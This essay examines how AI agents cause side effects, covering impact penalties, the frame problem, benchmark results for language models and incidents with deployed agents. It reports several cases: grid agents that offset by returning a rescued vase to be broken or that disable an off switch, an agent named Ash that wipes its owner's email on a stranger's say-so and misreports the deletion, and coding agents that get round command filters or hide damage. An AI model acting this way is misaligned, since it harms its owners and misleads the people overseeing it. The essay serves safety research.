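AI safety researchers worked on this between 2016 and 2020 in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to obtain a numerical reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can anticipate every such case. One of the paper's suggestions is to penalize "change to the environment" in general, which requires a definition of change.

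Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divided such a penalty into two parts. The baseline is a state with which to compare the actual one, and the deviation measure is a number for how much the two differ. After each action, the agent receives:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation measure, and β is the weight of the penalty. The weight should be large enough that the agent walks around a vase to avoid breaking it, but small enough that the agent still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

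They compared three baselines:

- **Starting state.** The state in which the agent began.
- **Inaction from the start.** The state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at all.
- **Stepwise inaction.** The state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in place of its most recent action.

The choice matters even in a simple case. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. At the start, the cup is on the table, the lamp is off and Alice has a sandwich. The robot turns on the lamp, then moves the cup to the shelf while Alice eats her sandwich.

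| | Actual result | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | On the shelf | On the table | On the table | On the table |
| Sandwich | Eaten | Uneaten | Eaten | Eaten |
| Lamp | On | Off | Off | On |
| Side effects, leaving out the cup | | Sandwich, lamp | Lamp | None |

After the robot moves the cup, the number of side effects depends on the baseline. Compared with the starting state, there are two, the missing sandwich and the lit lamp. Compared with the robot never having acted, only the lamp counts, because Alice would have eaten the sandwich anyway. Under stepwise inaction, which compares the result with skipping only the last action, there are none, because the lamp was already on before that action. The robot would have been penalized for the lamp one step earlier.

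### Rescuing a vase and then breaking it

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines on agents moving around small grids. They scored behaviour from 0 (unwanted) to 1 (best possible). For each penalty, they tried eight values of the weight β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the highest-scoring one, so a penalty that scored 0 did badly at all eight weights.

In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent travels to a goal square. Taking the sushi off the belt doesn't change the length of the journey. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three deviation measures led the agent to remove the sushi so that nobody could eat it, for a score of 0. Under the third measure, the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did, so it had no influence. With either form of inaction as the baseline, scores were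 close to 1.

In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent's task is to take it off. Measured against inaction from the start, an intact vase is therefore a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. With several of the penalties, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on to be broken. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Stepwise inaction prevented it by penalizing each change only once.

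Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing for one step would not have saved it. The remedy is to simulate doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state, and to compare what happens later in each.

This remedy still misses some effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so it has no incentive to close the door. The paper therefore recommends inaction from the start, the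 baseline that had led to offsetting two years earlier.

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both reverse a difference the agent has made. We want the agent to close the door because the broken vase would be an unintended result, but we don't want it to put the other vase back, because saving that vase was its task. Neither baseline contains information about which results were intended.

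"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely just stop. On a winding road, a driverless car would crash if it started doing nothing at almost any point. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so under stepwise inaction the car gets no penalty for spilling it. Following the road would be a better baseline for a car, but Krakovna and colleagues found it hard to define such a baseline for tasks in general. In 2020 they took the baseline as given and left the choice of one to later work.

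### Measuring the difference

The simplest deviation measure they tested depends on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y, and 0 if it can't. A more refined version also counts the number of steps. Unreachability is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the current state and s′ is the baseline. It equals 1 after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one.

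Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced to correct this, is the average loss of access to all possible states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of possible states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x in S. Suppose a world contains only three vases, each either intact or broken, and the agent can break them but not mend them. This world has eight possible states, and the agent can reach all of them while every vase is intact. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only the four states in which that vase is broken, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking two gives a penalty of 0.75, and breaking all three gives 0.875.

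In such a world, breaking k vases always gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The penalty rises from 0.5 for one vase to 0.875 for three, but it is already 0.999 for ten, so the measure hardly distinguishes ten broken vases from a hundred.

Relative reachability also depends on vocabulary, though adding fridgeons doesn't change the penalty. They would add a million items to a count of changed fluents, but no new states, because the state of the fridge already determines which particles are fridgeons. Distinctions that add states can change the penalty. If the vocabulary describes a single vase only as "intact" or "broken", breaking it removes one of two states, for a penalty of 0.5. If the vocabulary also distinguishes ten places where the robot could put an intact vase, but not where the pieces are, breaking the vase removes ten of eleven states, and the penalty rises to 0.91. Amodei and colleagues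 had foreseen this kind of problem, noting that a spinning fan could count as constant or constantly changing, depending on the representation.

As one remedy, Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. The measure would then depend more on what people value and less on how many words the vocabulary has for it.

Another choice is whether to penalize an agent only for losing options or also for gaining them. One test used inaction from the start as the baseline and included an off switch that would stop the agent before it reached its goal. Agents disabled the switch under the versions of relative reachability that penalized only losses, but left it alone under those that also penalized gains. However, penalizing gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

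The 2020 paper derives a similar measure from one reason to care about side effects, which is that we may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. The agent gets extra reward for staying able to complete future tasks, but only those that would still have been possible if it had done nothing. It therefore gains nothing by stopping the hungry person from eating the sushi. When actions have predictable results, this reward gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. The measure also treats every possible state as an equally likely future goal, so it still depends on how the vocabulary divides up the states.

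### Describing non-effects and wanting them

These papers connect side effects with the frame problem. Amodei and colleagues say in a footnote that the two intuitively seem related, and the 2018 paper mentions the connection in a sentence. The 2020 paper explains that avoiding unnecessary changes poses the same challenge as the frame problem, because the designer has to consider everything the agent should not affect.

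The household robot needed 99,500 frame axioms for things its actions don't change, and a designer who wrote a separate penalty for every unwanted change would face a similarly long list. In both fields, researchers replaced the list with a general rule that allows exceptions. Amodei and colleagues also give a reason to expect their rule to be right more often than not: the present state of the environment may already reflect what people want.

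But inertia is a prediction, while an impact penalty expresses a preference, and a robot can have one without the other. A robot with perfect causal laws can predict that it will break the vase and walk into it anyway, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. Conversely, a heavy penalty for taking bombs out of the room would not have stopped Dennett's R1, because it never inferred that the wagon would bring the bomb along. The two rules also fail in different ways. If opening the fridge moves the sofa, the frame axiom that opening the fridge leaves the sofa in place is false, but people may still want the sofa to stay where it was.

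A side-effect penalty also depends on solving the frame and ramification problems, because the agent has to predict both what its action will do and what would happen without it. In the 2018 experiments, the predictions of what would happen if the agent did nothing came from a perfect model of the environment. The exact calculation of relative reachability compared every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues describe as intractable beyond simple grids. The number of possible states for a household robot with 1,000 true-or-false fluents could have more than 300 digits, since there could be as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them.

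Another difference is the need for a baseline. In the basic situation calculus, nothing changes unless the agent acts, so the state before an action is the same as the state that would have followed if the agent had waited, and we can compare the result with either. If Alice can eat her sandwich while the robot is working, the two states can differ, and we have to choose which one to use.

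## Language models and indirect effects

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Nobody gives it effect axioms, frame axioms or causal laws. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the next word well, and any information it has gained about cups, lamps and wagons is somewhere in those weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the logical frame problem doesn't come up in the daily work of researchers who don't use symbolic representations.

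With a language model, nobody has to write axioms for the household robot, including the 99,500 frame axioms, or choose its fluents. But the model's predictions about a plan still need to be correct. After the robot takes the cup from the cupboard, the model should predict that the teapot is still on the shelf and that the spoon has moved with the cup. It should account for the spoon even if the user doesn't mention it.

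When a set of axioms gives a wrong prediction, we can find the false or missing axiom by reading them. We can't do this with a language model's weights, so most of the evidence about these models comes from asking them questions and marking the answers.

### Can a network learn what is relevant?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) and Samuels (2010), among others, for the view that the frame problem arises for neural networks too. A simple argument for this view applies however a system stores its knowledge. Suppose the designers of Dennett's robot replace its axioms with a network that has learned about bombs, wagons and extreme cold. In Gryz's version of the story, the cold makes it safe to pull out the wagon, but on a mild day what the network knows about extreme cold should not affect its decision. Storing the knowledge in weights instead of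 sentences doesn't explain how the relevant parts come to affect the decision when they should.

The usual reply is that a network can learn this. If using the relevant information improves its predictions, training will strengthen the connections that let it use that information, and nobody has to state a rule of relevance. Most current language models also have a suitable mechanism, called attention, which calculates for each word how much every earlier word should influence its processing. A text of 10,000 words contains about 50 million such pairs, which modern chips can process quickly. The model therefore doesn't have to examine facts one at a time, as R2D1 did, and its designers don't have to decide beforehand which facts may matter.

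This is a good answer to the claim that no computation could be both fast and open to any information, which was part of Fodor's case. But it doesn't guarantee that the model will use the right information. Attention works on the text in front of the model, so if the text never mentions the temperature, the model will consider checking it only if its weights lead it to. Training also rewards whatever worked on past text, which may be a poor guide to a combination that nobody has written about. We have to test how far learned relevance carries over to new cases.

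### Puzzles that supply every law

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on eight domains from planning competitions, including stacking blocks, delivering cargo and pointing satellites. Each question gives the laws of the domain in English, a starting state and a sequence of up to 19 actions. The model then has to work out, for example, what is true at the end. The researchers took the correct answers from states computed by an answer set solver, a kind of program that grew out of Reiter's default logic.

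The prompt contains all the laws and starting facts, so a wrong answer can't be due to missing knowledge. The test measures whether a model can draw the right conclusions from the prompt.

In the domains without added laws for indirect effects, GPT-4o correctly listed the properties of one object 88 per cent of the time after one action and 67 per cent after 19. As the sequence of actions grew longer in these domains, models tracked direct effects about equally well but did worse on facts that no action can change, such as which locations are connected. Handa and colleagues suggest that the models overlook these facts because the actions never mention them. Frame axioms were meant to cover such facts, although the errors here do not come from a missing axiom.

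Training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on questions of the same kind raised its accuracy by about 34 percentage points on average, enough to overtake GPT-4o. This supports the reply that networks can learn what matters, but only for familiar domains, since the training and test questions came from the same eight.

For the harder part of the test, Handa and colleagues added laws that produce indirect effects up to four levels deep. In the blocks domain, the chain is:

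1. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.
2. A block is stable if it is clear and on the table.
3. A block can be painted if it is stable and the hand is empty.
4. A block is on display if it is paintable and nothing rests on it.

One question begins with seven blocks in two stacks:

```
b3
b5
b7
b1      b2
b4      b6
-------------- table
```

The hand lifts b3 off b5 and puts it on the table. The model has to list every property of the resulting state, including the negative ones.

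Block b3 is now on the table, so it is stable, can be painted and is on display. Block b5 has become clear, but it isn't stable because it rests on b7. GPT-4o's answer listed all these new properties correctly. It also listed b4 and b6 as clear, stable, paintable and on display, although the same answer had b1 on top of b4 and b2 on top of b6, and it wrongly listed b2 as not clear. Nine of the 24 statements were false, and all nine misapplied the laws to blocks that the two actions had not affected.

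A question that Handa and colleagues gave to o1-preview, a model that OpenAI had optimized for reasoning, went wrong differently. The hand removes b9 from a stack, and by the laws it is then holding b9. No block can be painted while the hand is full, so b5, which stands alone on the table, loses that property without anyone going near it. The model assumed instead that b9 had gone onto the table and that the hand was empty, and it listed b5 as paintable. One mistake about a direct effect had spoiled the indirect effects that depended on it. (The question's wording may have contributed, since it had "removed" where the laws had "unstacked".)

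The scores depend heavily on the form of the question:

| Number of actions | GPT-4o, written answers | o1-preview, written answers | GPT-4o, true or false | o1-preview, true or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 81% | 86% |
| 10 | 0% | 23% | 57% | 79% |
| 19 | 0% | 8% | 57% | 71% |

Handa and colleagues report in their abstract that, over all lengths, GPT-4o scored 0 on written answers and o1-preview scored 18.4 per cent. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because an answer that leaves out a property counts as wrong. A model that got each statement right 95 per cent of the time would produce a perfect list of 24 statements only 29 per cent of the time. The samples are also tiny. Judging by the published margins of error, o1-preview gave 7 correct answers out of 38, which is compatible with a true rate between about 9 and 33 per cent.

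The true-or-false scores are higher, but guessing would score 50 per cent, and GPT-4o did little better than that on the longer sequences. The averages for o1-preview also exclude a group of longer questions that it didn't answer. Even so, the results show that both models were unreliable at deriving indirect effects from laws they had just read. Handa and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had memorized the well-known original domains and so tended to ignore the added laws.

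Both models date from 2024 and have long had successors, so the scores are no guide to what a current model can do.

### One action at a time

*ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) improved such scores without changing the models. Its method first has a language model extract the starting state, the actions and the question from the text. It then calls the model once for each action, giving it the current state, the action and a description of the domain. The model checks whether the action is possible and writes out the new state. In a last call, the model compares the question with the final state.

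This is close to what STRIPS did, except that the domain description is in English instead of formulas. A person still has to write it, along with some worked examples.

Wu and Liu tried the method with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. On questions from ActionReasoningBench, the gains were often large, but not everywhere:

| Type of question | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with ProRAC | DeepSeek-V3 alone | DeepSeek-V3 with ProRAC |
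|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of an action, cargo domain | 46% | 91% | 52% | 100% |
| Effects of an action, satellite domain | 79% | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| Whole state, grid domain | 80% | 53% | 73% | 69% |

ProRAC's last step returns "true" or "false", so these figures aren't comparable with the 18.4 per cent for written answers. Wu and Liu also corrected the wrong labels they could identify in the benchmark, which makes comparisons with the earlier scores even less exact.

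In the grid domain, a robot moves between locations, and the starting state lists every connection between them. Wu and Liu think this much detail made it hard for the models to extract and update the state. Errors can be expected with any large state, because ProRAC has the model write out the whole state after every action, whereas a STRIPS program leaves unaffected facts alone. Suppose a state contains 50 facts and the model copies each one correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. Over 19 actions it makes 950 copies, and if the errors are independent, the chance that all are right is only 39 per cent. Weak models suffer most from such errors. With GPT-4o-mini, ProRAC lowered the score for effects in one domain from 85 to 60 per cent.

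Easier tests leave less room for improvement. TRAC uses only the blocks domain and at most five actions, and ProRAC answered every question correctly with all three models. On ACPBench, which covers more domains, GPT-4o alone scored between 90 and 100 per cent on true-or-false questions about the results of actions. It did worse at judging whether a whole sequence of actions was possible and reached its goal, scoring between 40 and 100 per cent. Neither test adds laws for indirect effects like those in ActionReasoningBench.

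Wu and Liu sorted the remaining errors, from ProRAC and from ordinary prompting, under the three classical problems:

- **Frame problem.** The model changes the state of an object that the action didn't affect, or fails to update one that it did.
- **Ramification problem.** The model moves a block from a stack to the table and notes that this block is clear, but misses that the block underneath is now clear too.
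- **Qualification problem.** The model ignores a stated precondition, or invents one and wrongly rejects the action.

The ramification errors fit their label well, but the frame and qualification errors fit theirs less well. The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged, whereas failing to update an object that the action directly affects is a mistake about what changes. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions for an action, but here the list was complete and the model didn't follow it. McCarthy and Hayes lacked a short way to write down what they knew, while these models were given everything in writing and made mistakes in using it. The models' errors therefore involve the same kinds of facts as the original problems but have a different cause.

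If deduction is the weak point, a program that doesn't make such mistakes can do it instead. In LLM+AL, a system by Ishay and Lee (2025) that Wu and Liu describe, the language model only translates the problem into an action language, and a solver works out the consequences. The solver handles inertia and indirect effects correctly as long as the translation is correct. Wu and Liu report that the system does well on planning tasks, but that a person has to intervene when the model repeatedly gets the translation wrong.

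Such errors are easy to make. Take the law "blocks are stable when clear and on the table". A literal translation is:

clear(b) ∧ on_table(b) ⇒ stable(b)

If someone now puts another block on top of b, nothing in this law makes b unstable, so inertia keeps it stable. The English sentence meant "exactly when", so the translation needs two more laws, one for a block that isn't clear and one for a block that isn't on the table. A human reader supplies them without noticing. If the model omits them, the solver will validly derive a false prediction.

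### When nobody supplies the laws

All of these tests use what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls microworlds, where the set of facts that could matter is fixed and known in advance. Critics of classical AI have long objected that success in microworlds doesn't carry over to everyday life. A household robot isn't given a list of laws with its instructions. If it breaks something, it may have lacked the knowledge to predict the damage, failed to apply knowledge it had, or predicted the damage and gone ahead anyway.

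Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test directly whether models can judge relevance. The model plays a city guide whose client wants to go to the library. The prompt lists ten facts, including that mimosa is in bloom in a park, that trains are running late, and that an apartment building could collapse at any moment. The model must decide which facts affect the route and suggest a route. It must then revise the plan because a path near the café has closed and the client also wants to take a train to a museum.

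Oka ran the prompt five times on each of 13 models or model versions. Out of a maximum score of 60, OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Small open models did much worse, and one scored 0 every time. Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the capacities needed to respond to the problem in a meaningful and stable way.

The design is too weak to support much of a conclusion. It used one prompt, and the only marker was GPT-4o, which was also one of the models under test. Hiding the models' names from it doesn't rule out a preference for answers like its own. The prompt gives no map, so no route is correct, and the marks reward qualities such as flexibility and clarity. The most serious weakness is that the prompt contains only ten facts, and the models were asked outright which of them matter. R2D1 had thousands of implications to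 consider and nobody to narrow them down. Sorting ten facts is a much easier task, and a high score on it shows little about whether a model would think of an important fact that nobody had listed.

### The agent that reset its email

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes language models in a less tidy setting. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty researchers tried to make a group of AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, stored memories and the ability to run commands on their own machines. One agent, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to Wendler.

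Shapira, who had no authority over Ash, emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash agreed, then let slip in a chat channel that there was a secret, and Shapira asked it to delete the email. Ash's email program had no command for deleting a single message, so Ash offered several alternatives. It thought the cleanest was for Shapira to delete her own copy. Another was to reset the whole account, which Ash warned "would delete ALL emails, not just one". Shapira chose the reset. Ash looked for other options, then proposed the reset again as a "nuclear" solution, asked her to confirm, and ran it.

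The reset wiped the email setup on Ash's machine, and Wendler had to redo the setup, which had taken a lot of work the first time. Wendler found the message containing the secret still in the mailbox on the email provider's website, although Ash had reported it deleted.

Shapira and colleagues compare this to the frame problem. In their view, Ash didn't understand how its actions would affect the wider system, and failed to realize that Wendler would lose the use of the email too. (The paper refers to Ash deleting its mail server. The web version of *Agents of Chaos* more accurately calls it a mail application.)

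The comparison is only partly right. Dennett's R1 never inferred that the bomb would come out with the wagon, whereas Ash predicted a very large side effect, announced it and asked for confirmation. Ash may have failed to connect the loss of all the emails with Wendler's need for them, but its warning makes a simple oversight unlikely.

Missing knowledge did play a part, and it explains why the plan failed to remove the secret. Ash expected the reset to delete the messages, but it deleted only the local setup. If Ash had known this, it would have had no reason to run the command.

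Ash's missing knowledge doesn't excuse its decision. Ash predicted that the reset would destroy all of its owner's emails to get rid of one, and went ahead with approval from someone who had no right to give it. If the prediction had been true, the harm would have been greater. Poor choice therefore best explains the damage, though missing knowledge contributed. With better causal laws, Ash would have spared Wendler the trouble on this occasion, but it would not have learned to ask him first.

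Another case from the study looks more like a missed consequence. According to the *Agents of Chaos* website, researchers repeatedly sent an agent attachments of about 10 megabytes, and its stored memory also kept growing, until its email server stopped working. The owner received no warning. A language model could easily explain, if asked, that every saved file takes up space and that a full disk stops the mail. The most likely explanation is that the agent had this knowledge but didn't apply it.

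Two incidents can't show how common such failures are, but *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) provides more recent and systematic evidence from 11 frontier models and 201 office tasks. In 15.2 per cent of runs, the agents caused side effects that the user hadn't authorized. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8 per cent. Rates were highest when instructions were ambiguous, but still averaged 8.4 per cent on tasks with clear instructions and a trap in their structure. Unauthorized side effects were more frequent where one part of the system depended on another or where several tools were linked, which is also where actions have the most indirect effects.

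These figures measure what the agents did, not what they expected to happen. An agent that overwrites a shared calendar may not have known that colleagues used it, may have known but not thought of them, or may have considered the change acceptable. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask each agent to list the consequences of its plan before it acts, then compare the list with what happened.

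## Listing every side effect in an open world

An open world contains objects, properties or laws that are missing from an agent's domain description. An agent that lists the side effects of its plan before acting in such a world can't guarantee that the list is complete, even if every item on it is correct.

Suppose a household robot is about to turn on a lamp and tries to list every side effect. What it knows is consistent with either of two houses. In one, a light sensor opens the back door when the lamp comes on. The other has no sensor. The robot has the same information in both houses, so it produces the same list, which will be wrong in one of them whether or not it includes the door opening.

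The robot could search for a sensor, which would rule out one of the houses. Many others would still fit its information, including one where a neighbour takes the light as an invitation to visit. The robot could guarantee a complete list only by ruling out every house in which the lamp has an unlisted effect. A completeness proof can't do this, because it shows only that a list contains everything that follows from the domain description, and all these houses fit the same description.

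The argument doesn't apply to a closed setting such as chess, where the rules determine everything a move does to the board. It also doesn't rule out a blanket warning that anything may change, which omits no side effects but doesn't help anyone choose a plan.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give real examples of such gaps. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only after people in Asia began using the product. In Boston, driverless cars stopped for seagulls in the road because their designers hadn't included the fact that edging forward makes the birds move.

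Descriptions also leave out people and how they react. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that the unforeseen consequences of AI affect the human social world as much as the physical one, so a model of physics alone is not enough. For example, a robot cannot use physical laws to rule out a visit from a neighbour.

### Deleting one law

Inertia makes these gaps worse, because it turns a missing law into a definite prediction that nothing changes. Take a lamp whose light opens a door, through which the cat leaves. Two causal laws describe this:

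lamp ⇒ door_open

door_open ⇒ ¬cat_inside

At the start, the lamp is off, the door is closed and the cat is inside. Someone turns on the lamp. Under McCain and Turner's condition, which requires a cause for every change, the only possible result is that the lamp is on, the door is open and the cat is outside.

Now delete the law that the lamp opens the door, and test that result again alongside its rival:

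| Candidate state | Values that did not change | What we can derive after adding lamp | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp, door_open, ¬cat_inside | None | lamp | Fails, because nothing opens the door |
| lamp, ¬door_open, cat_inside | ¬door_open, cat_inside | lamp, ¬door_open, cat_inside | Passes |

The other two states in which the lamp is on also fail because each includes a change without a cause. The shorter description therefore implies that the cat is still inside and excludes what actually happens.

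Successor state axioms give the same wrong answer, because they assume that the list of causes is complete. Without the sensor, the axiom for the door is just:

door_open(do(a, s)) ≡ door_open(s)

We need inertia to derive anything about the cat, but it leads us to conclude that the cat stays in just as firmly as we conclude that the sofa stays put. We reach both conclusions because the description contains no law by which either would move. Such a law exists only for the cat, and the description omits it.

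If the description has no fluent for the cat, the system makes no prediction about it. But anyone who takes the list of side effects to be complete will still conclude that the cat is safe.

### What can spoil a telephone call

So far, the action itself has succeeded, and only its indirect effects have been left out. Direct effects are uncertain too, because nobody can list every condition an action needs to succeed. This is called the qualification problem.

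For their example of the telephone call, McCarthy and Hayes listed seven things that could go wrong:

- The page with the number is missing from the book.
- The caller is blind.
- Someone has inked out the number.
- The telephone company made the entry incorrectly.
- The other person got a telephone only recently.
- The telephone system is out of order.
- The other person is suddenly incapacitated.

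We could add a condition to the law about dialling to rule out each of these, but we could always think of more. McCarthy and Hayes described the difficulty as "the impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong".

The name "qualification problem" appears in a later paper, McCarthy's *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), which considers the rule that people can cross a river by getting into a boat and propelling it to the other side. The rule fails if a rowboat leaks or has no oars. Even after those conditions are added, a critic can point out that a passing hawk might drop a cow turd into the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

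Even a complete list of conditions would be awkward to use. If the law about dialling contained all of them, the caller would have to establish that the exchange was working, that the other person was well, and so on, before concluding that the call would go through, but people dial without checking any of this.

McCarthy and Hayes therefore suggested a law that dialling *normally* leads to a conversation. A program could then conclude that dialling will *probably* lead to one, unless it has a statement to the contrary. This was an early form of default reasoning. McCarthy later proposed circumscription for the same purpose, as a way to conjecture that nothing prevents the use of the boat except the obstacles we know about. He thought the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem, though he had not fully worked out the reduction. The two problems are similar because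 we assume that a boat works unless something prevents it, much as we assume that a fluent persists unless something changes it.

Unlisted preconditions make a list of effects wrong in two ways. If the telephone book has the wrong number, for example, the list of a call's effects includes a conversation that doesn't take place and omits the ringing of a stranger's telephone. Failed actions seldom leave everything as it was, and each way of failing has its own consequences, so a system with perfect laws for successful calls could still fail to predict what happens when a call goes wrong.

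### Plans that contain programs

Many plans now include running a program, such as a script that tidies a folder. Even if we have the program's complete text and know exactly what each instruction does, there is a limit to what we can work out about its effects.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

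The same reasoning covers effects such as deleting a file. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program would delete the file `accounts`. For any program P that only calculates and never touches a file, we could write a new program that runs P and then deletes `accounts`. The new program deletes the file exactly when P finishes, so the checker could also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

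The theorem rules out one checker that is always right about all programs. It leaves several useful things possible:

- We can prove that a particular program never deletes the file, as Dafny's verifier does when it checks a "modifies" clause.
- A checker can answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", and be right whenever it gives a definite answer.
- If we know the program's inputs and stop it after an hour, we can find out what it does in that hour by running a copy.
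- We can run the program without permission to delete the file, and then we don't need to know whether it would have tried.

The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle we could check them all, but one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion states, which is too many to check in practice.

Rice's theorem is therefore a much narrower obstacle than an open world. It limits what we can deduce when we already have all the facts, while the argument about the two houses applies even to a system that can deduce everything instantly. Both obstacles can apply to the same script. If it downloads more code when it runs, we don't have the complete program to analyse.

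### Promising less

A system could give up the claim to completeness and promise something weaker. There are four common proposals, and each has a cost.

One option is to list only the important effects. People are more likely to read five lines than five thousand, so some threshold is necessary. But a system has to derive an effect before it can judge its importance, unless it has a rule for what to skip. In the earlier example, the system never derived the cat's escape, so it never judged whether the escape was important. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards Safe World Models* that a model may contain everything relevant to its task and still lack a fact needed to choose a safe action. Small effects can also add up. One 10-megabyte attachment is hardly worth mentioning, but in Shapira and colleagues' study, repeated attachments helped to stop an email server.

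Another proposal is to attach probabilities. McCarthy and Hayes objected in 1969 that the information needed to assign them is not ordinarily available, and that it is unclear how to attach them to statements about "all" or "some" things. The first objection has less force today where a system has a long record. If people found an unlisted effect after 6 of 200 similar plans, the system could reasonably add "3 per cent chance of something else" to its next list. This usefully acknowledges that the list may be incomplete, but it doesn't indicate what to look for, and it assumes that the next plan resembles the earlier ones.

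The record can also mislead if the system chooses the plan. Wang and colleagues point out that a planner can favour actions whose outcomes its model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans and picks the one with the least predicted damage. All of them would do serious harm, but the model lacks a law and so predicts that one is harmless. The planner picks that plan, even though the model is wrong about only 1 per cent of the plans.

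A more cautious system could mark every fluent as "unknown" after an action unless it has positive evidence about that fluent. This removes the false prediction about the cat, but also nearly all the true ones. If an action changes 5 of a robot's 1,000 fluents, the other 995 become unknown. The proof about the telephone call also fails again. The robot could check each fact by looking, but this takes time. It also can't mark a fluent as unknown if its model doesn't include that fluent.

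The remaining proposal is to over-approximate by listing everything that *might* change. A "modifies" clause does this for a procedure, even if the procedure usually leaves most of the listed objects unchanged. The list omits nothing as long as its bound on what can change is correct, but that bound also depends on laws. A robot arm one metre long can't touch a vase three metres away, but it can move the vase by pulling the tablecloth under it.

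Over-approximation also produces false alarms, and people stop reading them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some users had turned on "YOLO mode", in which the agent runs without asking, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

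### Preventing effects instead of predicting them

Restricting access makes part of a closure axiom true, where otherwise we would have to assume it. If only one program can write to a folder, any change to the folder came from that program. Restricting access also reduces the side effects that need predicting. For example, a robot without a key to the nursery doesn't need to predict what it would break there.

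The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected show why prediction alone is not enough for agents that run commands. Of the 290 reports, 207 involved either confirmed harm (158) or a demonstrated attack (49). The remaining 83 described weaknesses that had not yet led to either. Among the 207, where the relevant details were known:

- 44 per cent involved overwriting or otherwise writing files, 39 per cent deleting them and 17 per cent leaking secrets.
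- 42 per cent involved harm outside the project the agent was working on.
- In 68 per cent, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.
- In 40 per cent, the user could not fully recover what was lost.

These figures show what the damage looks like when people notice it, but not how often agents cause it, because nobody reports uneventful sessions.

Often the command's effects were hard to predict from its text. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because a tilde that isn't quoted or escaped is shorthand for that directory. Filters that block dangerous commands are unreliable for a related reason. If a filter blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, an agent can still delete them with a line of Python.

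Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system, YoloFS, that controls effects on files whatever command causes them. It has three parts:

1. Staging. The agent's changes go into a separate area, and the real files stay as they were until the user accepts the changes.
2. Snapshots. After each command, the agent gets a summary of which files changed and can return to an earlier state.
3. Permissions. When a program tries to open a protected file, the system pauses it and asks the user. This has to happen beforehand, because nobody can undo the reading of a password.

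One test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as normal, but they were still in the staging area, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the success rate was 98 per cent without YoloFS and 99 per cent with it, and average interruptions fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task.

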